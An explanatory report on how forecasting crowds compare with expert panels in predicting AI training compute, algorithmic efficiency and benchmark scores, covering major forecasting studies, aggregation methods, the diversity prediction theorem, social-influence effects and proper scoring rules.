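# Whether forecasting crowds match expert consensus on AI compute and capability trends

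## Crowds, experts and what it means for them to agree

Crowd forecasting combines many people's estimates of a future event or quantity into one forecast, usually by taking the median, the value with half of the estimates above it and half below. Forecasters have tried it on elections, wars and epidemics, and more recently on artificial intelligence. Suppose a thousand people with no special knowledge of AI and a hundred AI researchers each forecast how much computation next year's largest AI training run will use. We can then ask whether the two groups' medians are close to each other, and whether either is close to the actual amount.

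Whether two forecasts agree is a separate question from whether they are accurate. Anyone can check agreement as soon as both forecasts are in, but checking accuracy means waiting for resolution, when the outcome is known and the question is settled by a rule its author wrote in advance. Combining agreement and accuracy gives four cases, illustrated below with invented figures for a training run that turns out to take 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

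| | At least one median near the outcome | Neither median near the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Medians close together** | Agree and right: crowd 0.9 × 10²⁷, experts 1.1 × 10²⁷ | Agree and wrong: crowd 2 × 10²⁶, experts 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| **Medians far apart** | Differ, one right: crowd 2 × 10²⁶, experts 1.1 × 10²⁷ | Differ, both wrong: crowd 2 × 10²⁶, experts 5 × 10²⁷ |

Every comparison of a crowd with experts belongs in one of these cells, but until a study's questions resolve, we can tell only which row it belongs in. The top right cell is the easiest to misread, because two groups with the same answer look like two pieces of evidence. If the crowd took its number from the experts' published forecasts, or if both groups read the same news, their agreement is only one piece of evidence. In the bottom right cell, one group's forecast is five times too high and the other's is five times too low,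 so the geometric mean of the two equals the outcome. Disagreement can therefore be useful to someone who combines the forecasts.

Whether a crowd's forecast is close to the experts' depends on the quantity being forecast and on how much the experts differ among themselves. A gap of ten percentage points is large if nearly all the experts' forecasts are within five points of one another, but small if they span sixty.

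Convergence, a shrinking gap between the crowd's forecast and the experts', needs similar care because either forecast may have moved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites surveys of AI researchers whose median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047 within a few years. A crowd that had always said 2047 would have converged with the experts without changing its forecast. The review leaves open whether the researchers had learned from events or were following an old habit of predicting that such AI was 15 to 25 years away.

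### Who the crowd is, and who the experts are

The word "crowd" covers at least four groups, and "non-expert" fits some of them much better than others.

A representative public sample is the group most readers will imagine. Its members match the population on traits such as age and education, or researchers weight their answers to correct for the differences. Few of them know much about AI, so "non-expert" is a fair label.

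Platform volunteers choose to sign up to a forecasting website such as Metaculus, or to answer a survey they saw online, and people who do this for questions about AI tend to follow AI. In a 2025 survey by the AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, 73 percent of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in the field, according to an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Four fifths of those had five years' experience or less, but about 60 of the 421 respondents had more, so the group was not made up entirely of laypeople.

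Superforecasters are people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The label comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed in forecasting contests in the 2010s. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), the questions in those contests looked a few weeks to several months ahead, and identifying highly skilled individuals was a key part of the project's approach. The term is now used more loosely. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the criteria vary between studies, and that recent work applies "superforecaster-level" to the combined forecast of a group of professionals. The selection neither requires nor rules out knowledge of AI.

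The nearest equivalent at Metaculus is its Pro Forecasters, whom it hires from the most accurate 2 percent of its users. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, they must also have forecast on at least 75 resolved questions, have at least a year of experience, have made forecasts in several subject areas and regularly explain their reasoning. Metaculus calls them "expert forecasters". This can be confusing because their expertise is in forecasting, so they count as part of the crowd for a question on AI.

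Evidence about one of these groups may not apply to another. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022) separates the claim that skilled forecasters beat the public from the claims that they beat simple statistical models and that they beat experts. Evidence that they beat the public does little to show that they beat experts. By the same reasoning, if superforecasters' forecasts are close to those of AI researchers, that is no evidence that the public's would be.

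The other group is domain experts, people with professional or academic knowledge of the subject. Writers often call their median forecast the "expert consensus", but a median exists even when experts disagree. Suppose fifty researchers expect a score of 30 percent on some test and fifty expect 90 percent. The median is by convention 60 percent, which none of them expects. If one more researcher who expects 90 percent joins the panel, the median rises to 90. A crowd forecast of 60 percent would match the first panel's median exactly but miss the second's by 30 points, although the panels differ by only one person. An expert median should therefore be reported with the spread of answers, such as the range containing the middle half.

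The median also depends on who is surveyed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, found that the difference between its median and another survey's was much smaller than the difference between its own Asian and North American respondents. Changing the mix of continents could therefore move "the expert view" more than changing the survey did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies framing effects and anchoring (the pull of the first number a respondent saw) as other distortions.

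Experts can't be assumed to be right, either. The 2017 survey cites a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It also gives a reason to hope that experts will do better in AI. Single breakthroughs are hard to foresee, but progress in fields such as computer hardware and genomics has been strikingly regular over longer periods, and so have some trends in AI performance. But anyone can extend a regular trend, so the regularity that might make experts accurate might also bring the crowd's forecasts close to theirs without any expertise.

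### Three things to forecast

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for a hundred days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because training compute grows by multiplication, forecasters do best to think in factors. A miss by a factor of two is modest, unlike a miss by a factor of a hundred. FLOPS, or FLOP per second, measures a machine's speed. One Metaculus tournament asked about both the operations in the largest training run and the speed of the fastest supercomputer, and a forecaster could be right about one and wrong about the other. Outsiders often have to estimate a model's training compute, so a question about it may be resolved using an estimate.

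Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. It has no natural unit, so researchers state it as a factor of improvement or as the time in which the required compute halves. If a model needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score last year and a better method needs 2.5 × 10²³ this year, efficiency has risen fourfold and the requirement has halved every six months. A developer who also has four times the compute can now match what the old method would have done with sixteen times the compute. Researchers can't measure efficiency directly. They estimate it by training models with old and new methods to the same score, or by fitting a curve to many published models, and the estimate depends on which score and models they choose. A forecast can therefore be wrong because the forecaster misjudged progress or because the way researchers measure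 it changed.

Benchmark scores record how an AI system does on a fixed set of tasks, usually as the percentage solved. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, instead puts the performance of the supplied starting code at 0 and that of human experts at 1, and Epoch AI estimates the theoretical maximum at about 1.82. On benchmarks that measure perplexity (roughly, how poorly a language model predicts a text), a lower number is better. Because a percentage cannot exceed 100, once systems score 90, the forecasts of two groups that both expect progress can differ by at most ten points, even if their views of AI have little in common.

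### Five studies and how they worked

Five studies supply much of the evidence on AI. Only two, XPT and LEAP, asked a crowd and domain experts the same questions, so only those two can show directly whether the groups agree. The other three can show how close a crowd came to the outcome.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Institute's publications give different numbers for each group. Rose Hadshar's post on the AI questions gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its tables list 88 superforecasters answering a single question, so the count of 80 must be too low. This report uses the split given in two posts by Bridget Williams, which is 89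 superforecasters and 80 experts. One of them, on biological risk, also reports that all 89 superforecasters filled in the survey before the tournament.

The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., which runs forecasting tournaments. Each had either earned the label in a 2015 study or done very well in the company's later short-run contests. The Institute found its experts by advertising and by approaching academic departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. A group recruited this way does not represent its field, as Williams says of the biologists, and its members probably worry about catastrophe more than most of their colleagues. Of the 80 experts, about 30 counted as domain experts on AI and 14 on biology.

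Participants first forecast alone, then in teams that argued and wrote up their reasons. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the discussion lasted four months. The final medians of the two groups are therefore not independent, which matters when treating their agreement as evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes when the forecasts were first scored. Participants competed for prizes for good written arguments and had incentives to be accurate. For years after 2030, when outcomes would come too late to score, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants would say. A separate survey put some of the questions to college graduates, mostly British and American, who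 are better educated than the general public.

**LEAP.** The same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and planned to survey it monthly for three years. At launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy and 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the US public also answer the surveys. Most of them had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the national population. Respondents typically forecast a value for 2030 or 2040, such as the share of working hours in which people use generative AI. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can see who changed their mind and when, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out.

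There are two reasons to be cautious about the panel's forecasts. On technical questions, the "expert" median includes answers from economists and policy specialists, who may know little about how developers train models. And the panelists' own opinions decide the outcome of at least one question, which asks what share of them will say, at the end of 2030, that events have most resembled a slow, a moderate or a rapid scenario of AI progress. A panelist can do well on that question by predicting how the others will answer.

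**Forecasting Our World in Data.** Metaculus launched this tournament in 2022 with a grant from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. Its 30 questions used measures from the statistics website Our World in Data, and each asked for values 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. One question concerned the largest training run, in FLOP. All 30 were open to Metaculus users, more than 2,000 people, but the average question drew only 19 of them. Nearly 20 Pro Forecasters answered 20 of the questions in a private space, with at least ten on each, so the design compares two crowds. Metaculus offered $8,000 for accuracy on the one-year forecasts, another $8,000 for accuracy on the three-year forecasts, and $4,000 for useful comments on the three longest horizons.

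The AI Progress tournament was a set of 111 questions that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) sorts them into benchmark scores, compute, counts of research papers and economic indicators. Between 25 and 100 people forecast each question he analyses, and there was prize money. The compute questions covered measures such as the performance of graphics chips per dollar and the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Prieto doubts that the supercomputer figure is very informative about AI, since those machines mostly run numerical simulations. Errors on these questions therefore cannot simply be treated as errors about training compute.

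**The AI Digest survey** mentioned above asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Five questions covered RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, and benchmarks for cybersecurity, everyday computer use and advanced mathematics. Four more asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models, and the last two covered the combined revenue of three AI companies and public worry about technology. The AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

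## How separate forecasts are combined into one

The publisher of a crowd forecast has to decide what to ask people for, which kind of average to take, whose answers to weight more heavily, and whether to adjust the result. Two organisations can therefore publish different numbers from the same individual forecasts, and part of any gap between a crowd and a panel of experts may come from how the forecasts were combined.

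### From individual answers to a published number

Organisers first collect each person's forecast in a usable form, a step called elicitation. On Metaculus, forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with a probability. For a quantity or a date, they draw a probability distribution by combining up to five bell-shaped curves, which shows their uncertainty as well as their middle guess. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for a while after a question opens, because the first few answers might pull later ones towards them.

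The combined forecast also depends on which average is used. Suppose five people forecast that a training run will take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The mean is 20 × 10²⁶, far from what any of them expects, while the median is 3 × 10²⁶. Lopsided sets of answers like this are common. In an experiment with 32 estimation questions, *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* found that the answers to 84 percent of them were consistent with a lognormal distribution, in which most estimates are fairly low and a few are extremely high. The median keeps those few from pulling up the combined forecast, even when they are right. In this example, it would still be 3 × 10²⁶ if the highest forecast were 5 × 10²⁶ instead of 90 × 10²⁶. The geometric mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. Here it is the fifth root of the five forecasts multiplied together, or about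 4.6 × 10²⁶.

Forecasts also go out of date, so Metaculus gives newer ones more weight. It keeps only each person's latest forecast, sorts these from oldest to newest, and takes a weighted median, the value at which half of the total weight lies on either side. Suppose the forecasts, from oldest to newest, are 20, 25, 30, 60 and 70 percent, with invented weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary median is 30 percent, but the weighted median is 60 percent because the newer forecasts, which seem to reflect new information, are higher and count for more.

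A fixed rule of this kind discounts old forecasts even when nothing has happened since. *Kairosis* (2024) proposes using the forecasts themselves to estimate when opinion last changed. The method weights each forecast by the probability that the last change had already happened when the forecast was made. Forecasts that almost certainly came after the change get nearly full weight, however old they are.

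Metaculus also guards against stale forecasts by automatically withdrawing a forecast once 10 percent of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster renews it or has changed the setting. In an example on the site, three people forecast 80, 60 and 20 percent, so the crowd's forecast is 60. When the person who forecast 60 withdraws, the crowd's forecast falls to 50, though nobody has changed their mind. A crowd can therefore seem to move toward or away from experts because some people stopped forecasting.

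Weighting forecasters by track record assumes that skill lasts, and there is decent evidence that it does. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that superforecasters, the top 2 percent in one year, typically stayed in that group. Metaculus therefore had good reason to build the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted and recalibrated each user's forecasts according to past performance. But it was barely more accurate than the simpler community median. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better) was 0.107, against 0.108 for the median. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives 0.122 against 0.127 over a wider set of questions, but notes that the difference can be larger in some categories, including AI. One likely reason for the small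 gain is that a median is already unaffected by how extreme the worst forecasts are, so weighting has less error to correct. Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024.

The last step, extremizing, applies only to probabilities. It moves an averaged probability away from 50 percent to correct for averaging, which treats separate pieces of evidence as though they were one. For example, if an event starts with a probability of 50 percent, two people might each find a different piece of evidence that alone justifies a forecast of 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces and knew they were independent would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or about 84 percent, while the average of the two forecasts is still 70 percent.

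To extremize, an analyst converts the average into odds, raises the odds to some power and converts the result back into a probability. In this example, the 70 percent average becomes 84 percent with a power of 2 and 78 percent with a power of 1.5. But if the two people had based their forecasts on the same article, 70 percent would have been right and the extremized forecast would be overconfident. The right power depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Analysts can only estimate it from past questions, and that estimate may not suit the next crowd or topic.

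### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging helps for a reason that needs no assumptions about psychology. The diversity prediction theorem states that the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. Call the individual forecasts xᵢ, their mean m and the true value t. Then

(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)².

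To prove it, split each person's error into two parts, xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t), and square both sides:

(xᵢ − t)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − t) + (m − t)².

When we average over all the forecasters, the middle term disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The average individual squared error therefore equals the variance plus the crowd's squared error, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

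Three people forecast 40, 60 and 80. Their mean is 60, and the variance is (400 + 0 + 400)/3, or about 267. The table shows what happens with two possible true values.

| True value | Individual squared errors | Average individual squared error | Variance of the forecasts | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 900, 100, 100 | 367 | 267 | 100 |
| 90 | 2,500, 900, 100 | 1,167 | 267 | 900 |

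The diversity is the same in both rows, but the crowd does nine times worse in the second because everyone's forecast there is too low. The person who said 80 in that row easily beats the crowd. The theorem guarantees only that the mean forecast will do at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average.

A more varied crowd is not necessarily more accurate. If forecasts of 40 and 80 are replaced with 20 and 100, the variance rises by 1,200, but so does the average individual squared error. The crowd's average forecast stays at 60, so if the true value is 70, its squared error is still 100. Diversity is useful when it comes from people knowing different things, because it then need not make their individual forecasts worse.

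The guarantee that a crowd's squared error won't exceed its members' average also covers the mean but not the median. If three people forecast 0, 0 and 90 and the true value is 90, the median has a squared error of 8,100, while the members' average is 5,400. The median does, however, protect against wild answers.

How much better a bigger crowd does depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each forecast misses by a random error with variance s², and any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², so the total comes to

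s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

If forecasters' errors are independent, their correlation r is zero and the variance of the average forecast's error is s²/n, where s² is the variance of each forecaster's error and n is the number of forecasters. Averaging 100 forecasts then reduces the variance to 0.01s². If r is 0.3, averaging 100 forecasts reduces it only to 0.307s², about the same as averaging 3.3 independent forecasts. Adding more forecasters barely reduces the variance further.

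| Correlation of errors | 10 forecasters are worth | 100 forecasters are worth | 1,000 forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Correlation also makes a crowd look more precise than it is, because people whose errors move together disagree less. With a hundred forecasters and r = 0.3, the usual estimate of the variance of the average, which is the sample variance divided by n, is about 44 times too small.

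A shared bias is worse still. If everyone's forecast is off by the same amount b on top of their random errors, the crowd's expected squared error is

b² + s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n,

and n does not appear in the first term at all. A million people who are all ten points too low produce an average that is ten points too low. On a single question, nobody can tell a shared bias from correlated bad luck. The difference only shows over many questions, where a bias keeps pointing the same way and random errors don't.

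### What a reliable crowd needs

The general conditions follow from that expression. First, the forecasters need some relevant information. If a large group of people who have never heard of FLOP are asked about training compute, their median answer may be stable, but nothing ties it to the true value, so b could have any value.

The forecasters' errors must also partly cancel. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022), textbooks usually assume that errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated and that people are right on average. Real crowds rarely meet either assumption fully. A crowd can still be useful if the correlation is low and the shared bias is small compared with its members' individual errors.

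Forecasters also have to report what they believe, because the theorem applies to whatever numbers they submit. A contest that rewards only the winner tempts them to make bolder forecasts than they believe, since a cautious forecast seldom comes first. Other incentives lead people to conform, as *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* found. A proper scoring rule is meant to remove both temptations by giving forecasters their best average score when they state their true beliefs. Metaculus designs its scores with this aim, according to its *Less Noise, More Truth*.

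The remaining condition is feedback, the only one that can reduce a shared bias. If a crowd learns that nearly all of its last twenty forecasts were too low, its members can raise their next ones, or the platform can adjust the average upward. The platform can also use past results to decide which forecasters to give more weight. But for feedback to work, there must be a good number of questions that are of the same kind as the open ones and resolve soon enough for people to learn from them.

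### When forecasters see one another's answers

On most platforms, people can read the crowd's current forecast and argue in the comments. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this helps. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 people on simple estimation tasks. Even mild social influence made their answers less varied without reducing the crowd's collective error. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers, which made the range a worse guide for an outsider. People also grew more confident as their estimates converged, although they had not become more accurate.

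*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites earlier work by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which people who received statistics or arguments from the previous round did better than people who received nothing. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, in which everyone had equal influence, a centralized network with an influential member in the middle, or a control group. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal. Group estimates improved in the decentralized networks and got worse in the centralized ones.

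A small example shows how both outcomes are possible. The true value is 100, and two people estimate 100 and 160, so their mean is 130. They see each other's answers.

- If both move halfway to the mean, they now say 115 and 145. The mean is still 130, but they disagree less and probably feel surer of themselves, as in the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues.
- If the accurate person stays put and the other moves halfway, the estimates are 100 and 145 and the mean improves to 122.5.
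- If the accurate person gives way and the other doesn't, the mean worsens to 137.5.

So the effect on the crowd's estimate depends on who changes their estimate more. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* builds on this idea and proposes using people's resistance to influence to improve the group's estimate. When both people move equally, the average individual squared error falls from 1,800 to 1,125, because the person who said 160 improves by more than the accurate person gets worse. The crowd's squared error stays at 900. A platform could therefore truthfully report that discussion made its users more accurate on average, even though its published forecast did not improve.

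Almaatouq and colleagues tried to reconcile the laboratory results by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks. They found that the best structure depends on people's initial estimates. Centralized influence gave lower errors when those estimates had a long tail of very high values, and decentralized influence did when they were closer to a bell curve. They reason that a few absurdly high answers dominate a mean, and that giving one randomly chosen person extra influence usually gives it to someone with a sensible estimate. I expect this to matter less for platforms that publish a median, which already resists absurd answers. The reanalysis also assumes that any social contact makes influence more centralized than it is when people answer independently, which is plausible but is a modelling choice.

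The crowds in these experiments had no outside authority to copy, but on many real questions they do, because experts publish their forecasts. Suppose the experts' median is 90, the crowd would forecast 60 on its own, and the true value turns out to be 72. If each member of the crowd moves 80 percent of the way to the experts' median, the crowd's forecast becomes 84.

| | Crowd left alone | Crowd that copies |
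|---|---|---|
| Crowd's forecast | 60 | 84 |
| Gap between crowd and experts | 30 | 6 |
| Crowd's error | 12 | 12 |
| Error of the crowd and experts averaged together | 3 | 15 |

Copying the experts has shrunk the gap between the two forecasts by four fifths but left the crowd exactly as accurate as before. The combined forecast is much worse, because the crowd no longer makes an independent error that offsets the experts' error. Copying is often sensible for someone who knows little about a subject, and it would have made the crowd far more accurate if the true value had been 88, but that accuracy would have come from the experts.

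### The general record of non-experts against experts

When technicalities and Yagudin searched for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts, they found very little good evidence. They were 99 percent confident that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95 percent confident that they beat simple models. But only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3 percent better. Other studies had too few experts to make a good combined forecast, or their experts had aims besides accuracy.

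People commonly misremember Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* as proof that generalists match experts. The "dilettantes" in its main experiment were experts with doctorates forecasting outside their own area. Undergraduates did far worse than both the dilettantes and the experts forecasting within their area.

The best-known claim in this field is that forecasters from the Good Judgment Project beat US intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30 percent. It became public in 2013, when the columnist David Ignatius published leaked results in the *Washington Post*. A later paper by Goldstein and colleagues, cited in support of the claim, found an even larger gap. The project's best method had an error score of 0.15, about 35 percent lower than the analysts' 0.23.

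But the two sides had combined their forecasts differently. The analysts used a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. The project's figure came from a method called All Surveys Logit, which took recent forecasts, weighted them by each person's past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, and then extremized the result. The project's forecasters did better than the analysts with this method, about as well when they used a prediction market too, and notably worse when their forecasts were simply averaged.

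The review's first version described the winning group as superforecasters. The reviewers corrected this after a reader objected that the pool included thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters, and a representative of Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool. Good Judgment has also acknowledged that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

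The reviewers still held that at least part of the advantage probably came from the method of combining forecasts. Their critic replied that nobody had separated this from other explanations, such as the gift cards that the project paid its forecasters, or a tendency among analysts to trust information more because it is secret. Both are right, as far as the evidence goes. Another commenter raised a further problem with using the result as evidence against experts. Analysts specialise, and a specialist in the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble, so it's possible that few of the analysts were domain experts on the questions they answered.

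*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) provides a cleaner comparison. In the study, 86 teams of scientists forecast up to twelve monthly measures for the United States, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias, from May 2020 to April 2021. A sample of 802 members of the public received the same historical data and answered the same kind of survey. Overall, the scientists were not significantly more accurate than the public. They did better on four of the twelve measures, and the evidence for a difference was substantial only for life satisfaction.

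The two groups' forecast trends overlapped for half the measures, and on nearly all of those both groups missed the outcome badly or came close to doing so. An obvious reason they agreed but were inaccurate is that everyone had started from the same graphs. The forecasts also covered the first year of the pandemic, when past trends may have been a poor guide.

The study's main test compared the errors of individual members of the public with those of individual teams of scientists, so neither side got the full benefit of averaging. By the diversity prediction theorem, the squared error of each side's mean forecast would have been no greater than the average squared error of its members' forecasts, and the side with more varied forecasts would have improved more. The result shows that scientists' individual forecasts were hardly better than laypeople's, but it doesn't show which group's combined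 forecast would have been more accurate.

The scientists also had trouble beating simple statistical methods. The Forecasting Collaborative compared their forecasts with the historical average, a random walk (roughly, the last value plus random changes like those seen before) and a straight-line trend. The scientists beat all three on only one of twelve measures. In a second tournament, which began six months later with 120 teams and newer data, they beat all three on five measures, though they did much worse than the straight line on political polarization. Teams did better if they had published on the topic, came from several disciplines, used simpler models or relied on past data. Only one of the top teams from the first tournament was among the winners of the second.

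## How forecast accuracy is scored

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Analysts average these numbers over many questions to compare a crowd with experts, or either of them with a trend line. Common rules can rank the same forecasters differently, so whether one group beat another depends partly on the rule used.

### Yes-or-no questions

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who gives an event probability p scores (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, treats 0.25 as the score of an uninformed forecaster, who says 50 percent every time.

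The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. With the sign reversed, so that lower is again better, it is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

Both rules are proper, so honest forecasts earn the best average score. To see this for the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The score they should expect is

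q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the term (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q. For the log score, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative for p < q and positive for p > q, so this penalty is also smallest at p = q.

Some scoring rules that look reasonable reward people for exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that scores people by the probability they placed on the correct answer. Someone asked whether a fair die will land on six should say 17 percent, but under this rule they would average 0.72 for saying so and 0.80 for saying 5 percent.

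Two proper scoring rules can give very different impressions of the same forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2 percent chance and another gives it 9 percent. These are close to the probabilities that superforecasters and domain experts in the XPT, respectively, gave for one AI result that later happened.

| | Forecast of 2 percent | Forecast of 9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.960 | 0.828 |
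| Log penalty if the event happens | 3.91 | 2.41 |
| Brier score if it doesn't happen | 0.0004 | 0.0081 |
| Log penalty if it doesn't happen | 0.020 | 0.094 |

Suppose one person gives an event a 2 percent chance, another gives it 9 percent, and the event happens. The lower forecast is 16 percent worse by the Brier score and 62 percent worse by the log score. The Brier scores are close because both forecasts were badly wrong. The difference in log scores is larger because it depends on the ratio of the probabilities, and 9 percent is four and a half times 2 percent.

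The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster wins. Suppose one person forecasts 2 percent on each of twenty questions, another forecasts 9 percent on each, and one of the twenty events happens. Lower totals are better under both rules. The person who said 2 percent wins on total Brier score, 0.968 to 0.982, but the person who said 9 percent wins on total log penalty, 4.20 to 4.30.

The log penalty has no upper limit. Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent improves the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if they are wrong, and a wrong forecast of 100 percent would receive an infinite penalty. Metaculus therefore accepts only probabilities between 0.1 and 99.9 percent. It still uses log scores because it wants its users to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in fifty matters. The Brier score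 barely separates those two forecasts, giving them 0.998 and 0.960 if the event happens.

An average Brier score is easier to interpret as a probability. Subtracting its square root from 1 gives the probability that a forecaster would have to put on the right answer every time to get that score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081, equivalent to putting 72 percent on the right answer every time, and the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, equivalent to 68 percent.

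### Forecasts of quantities

Questions about training compute or benchmark scores ask for a number. If a forecaster gives only a best guess, the natural score is the absolute error, the distance between the guess and the outcome. If they give a whole probability distribution, analysts often use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

Here y is the outcome, F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome of x or less, and 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. For every possible value x, the formula takes the Brier score for the yes-or-no question "will the outcome be x or less?" and adds up these scores.

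Suppose a forecaster thinks a system is equally likely to score 40 or 60 on a test, and it scores 70. For each value between 40 and 60, the forecaster gave a 50 percent chance that the score would be no higher. This adds a penalty of 0.25 per point over 20 points, or 5. Between 60 and 70, they were wrongly certain that the score would be no higher, which adds 1 per point over 10 points, or 10. The CRPS is the total, 15. A guess of 50 would have had a CRPS of 20, because the CRPS of a single number is its distance from the outcome.

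Many forecasters submit a few intervals instead of a full distribution. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes the interval score for such forecasts. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is the width u − l plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. Lower scores are better. An 80 percent interval has α = 0.2, so each unit of distance outside it adds as much to the score as ten units of width.

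That multiplier makes the score proper. If a forecaster raises the top of an 80 percent interval by one unit, the extra width always adds 1 to the penalty, but the change also subtracts 10 if the outcome lies above the interval. These effects balance on average when the chance of such an outcome is 10 percent, which is the chance that should remain above the top of an 80 percent interval if it reflects the forecaster's beliefs.

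The weighted interval score, or WIS, combines K intervals with the median m:

WIS = (½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ) / (K + ½),

where ISₖ is the score of the k-th interval. With many evenly spaced intervals it is close to the CRPS. Two forecasters who both give a median of 50, but different 80 percent intervals, show how it works.

| | Interval 40 to 60 | Interval 30 to 75 |
|---|---|---|
| WIS if the outcome is 55 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
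| WIS if the outcome is 70 | 14.7 | 9.7 |

Under the weighted interval score (WIS), a narrow interval scores better than a wide one when it contains the outcome and much worse when it doesn't. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. Researchers have used it to score people as well as models, as in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, so it can also be used to compare a crowd, a panel of experts and a statistical baseline.

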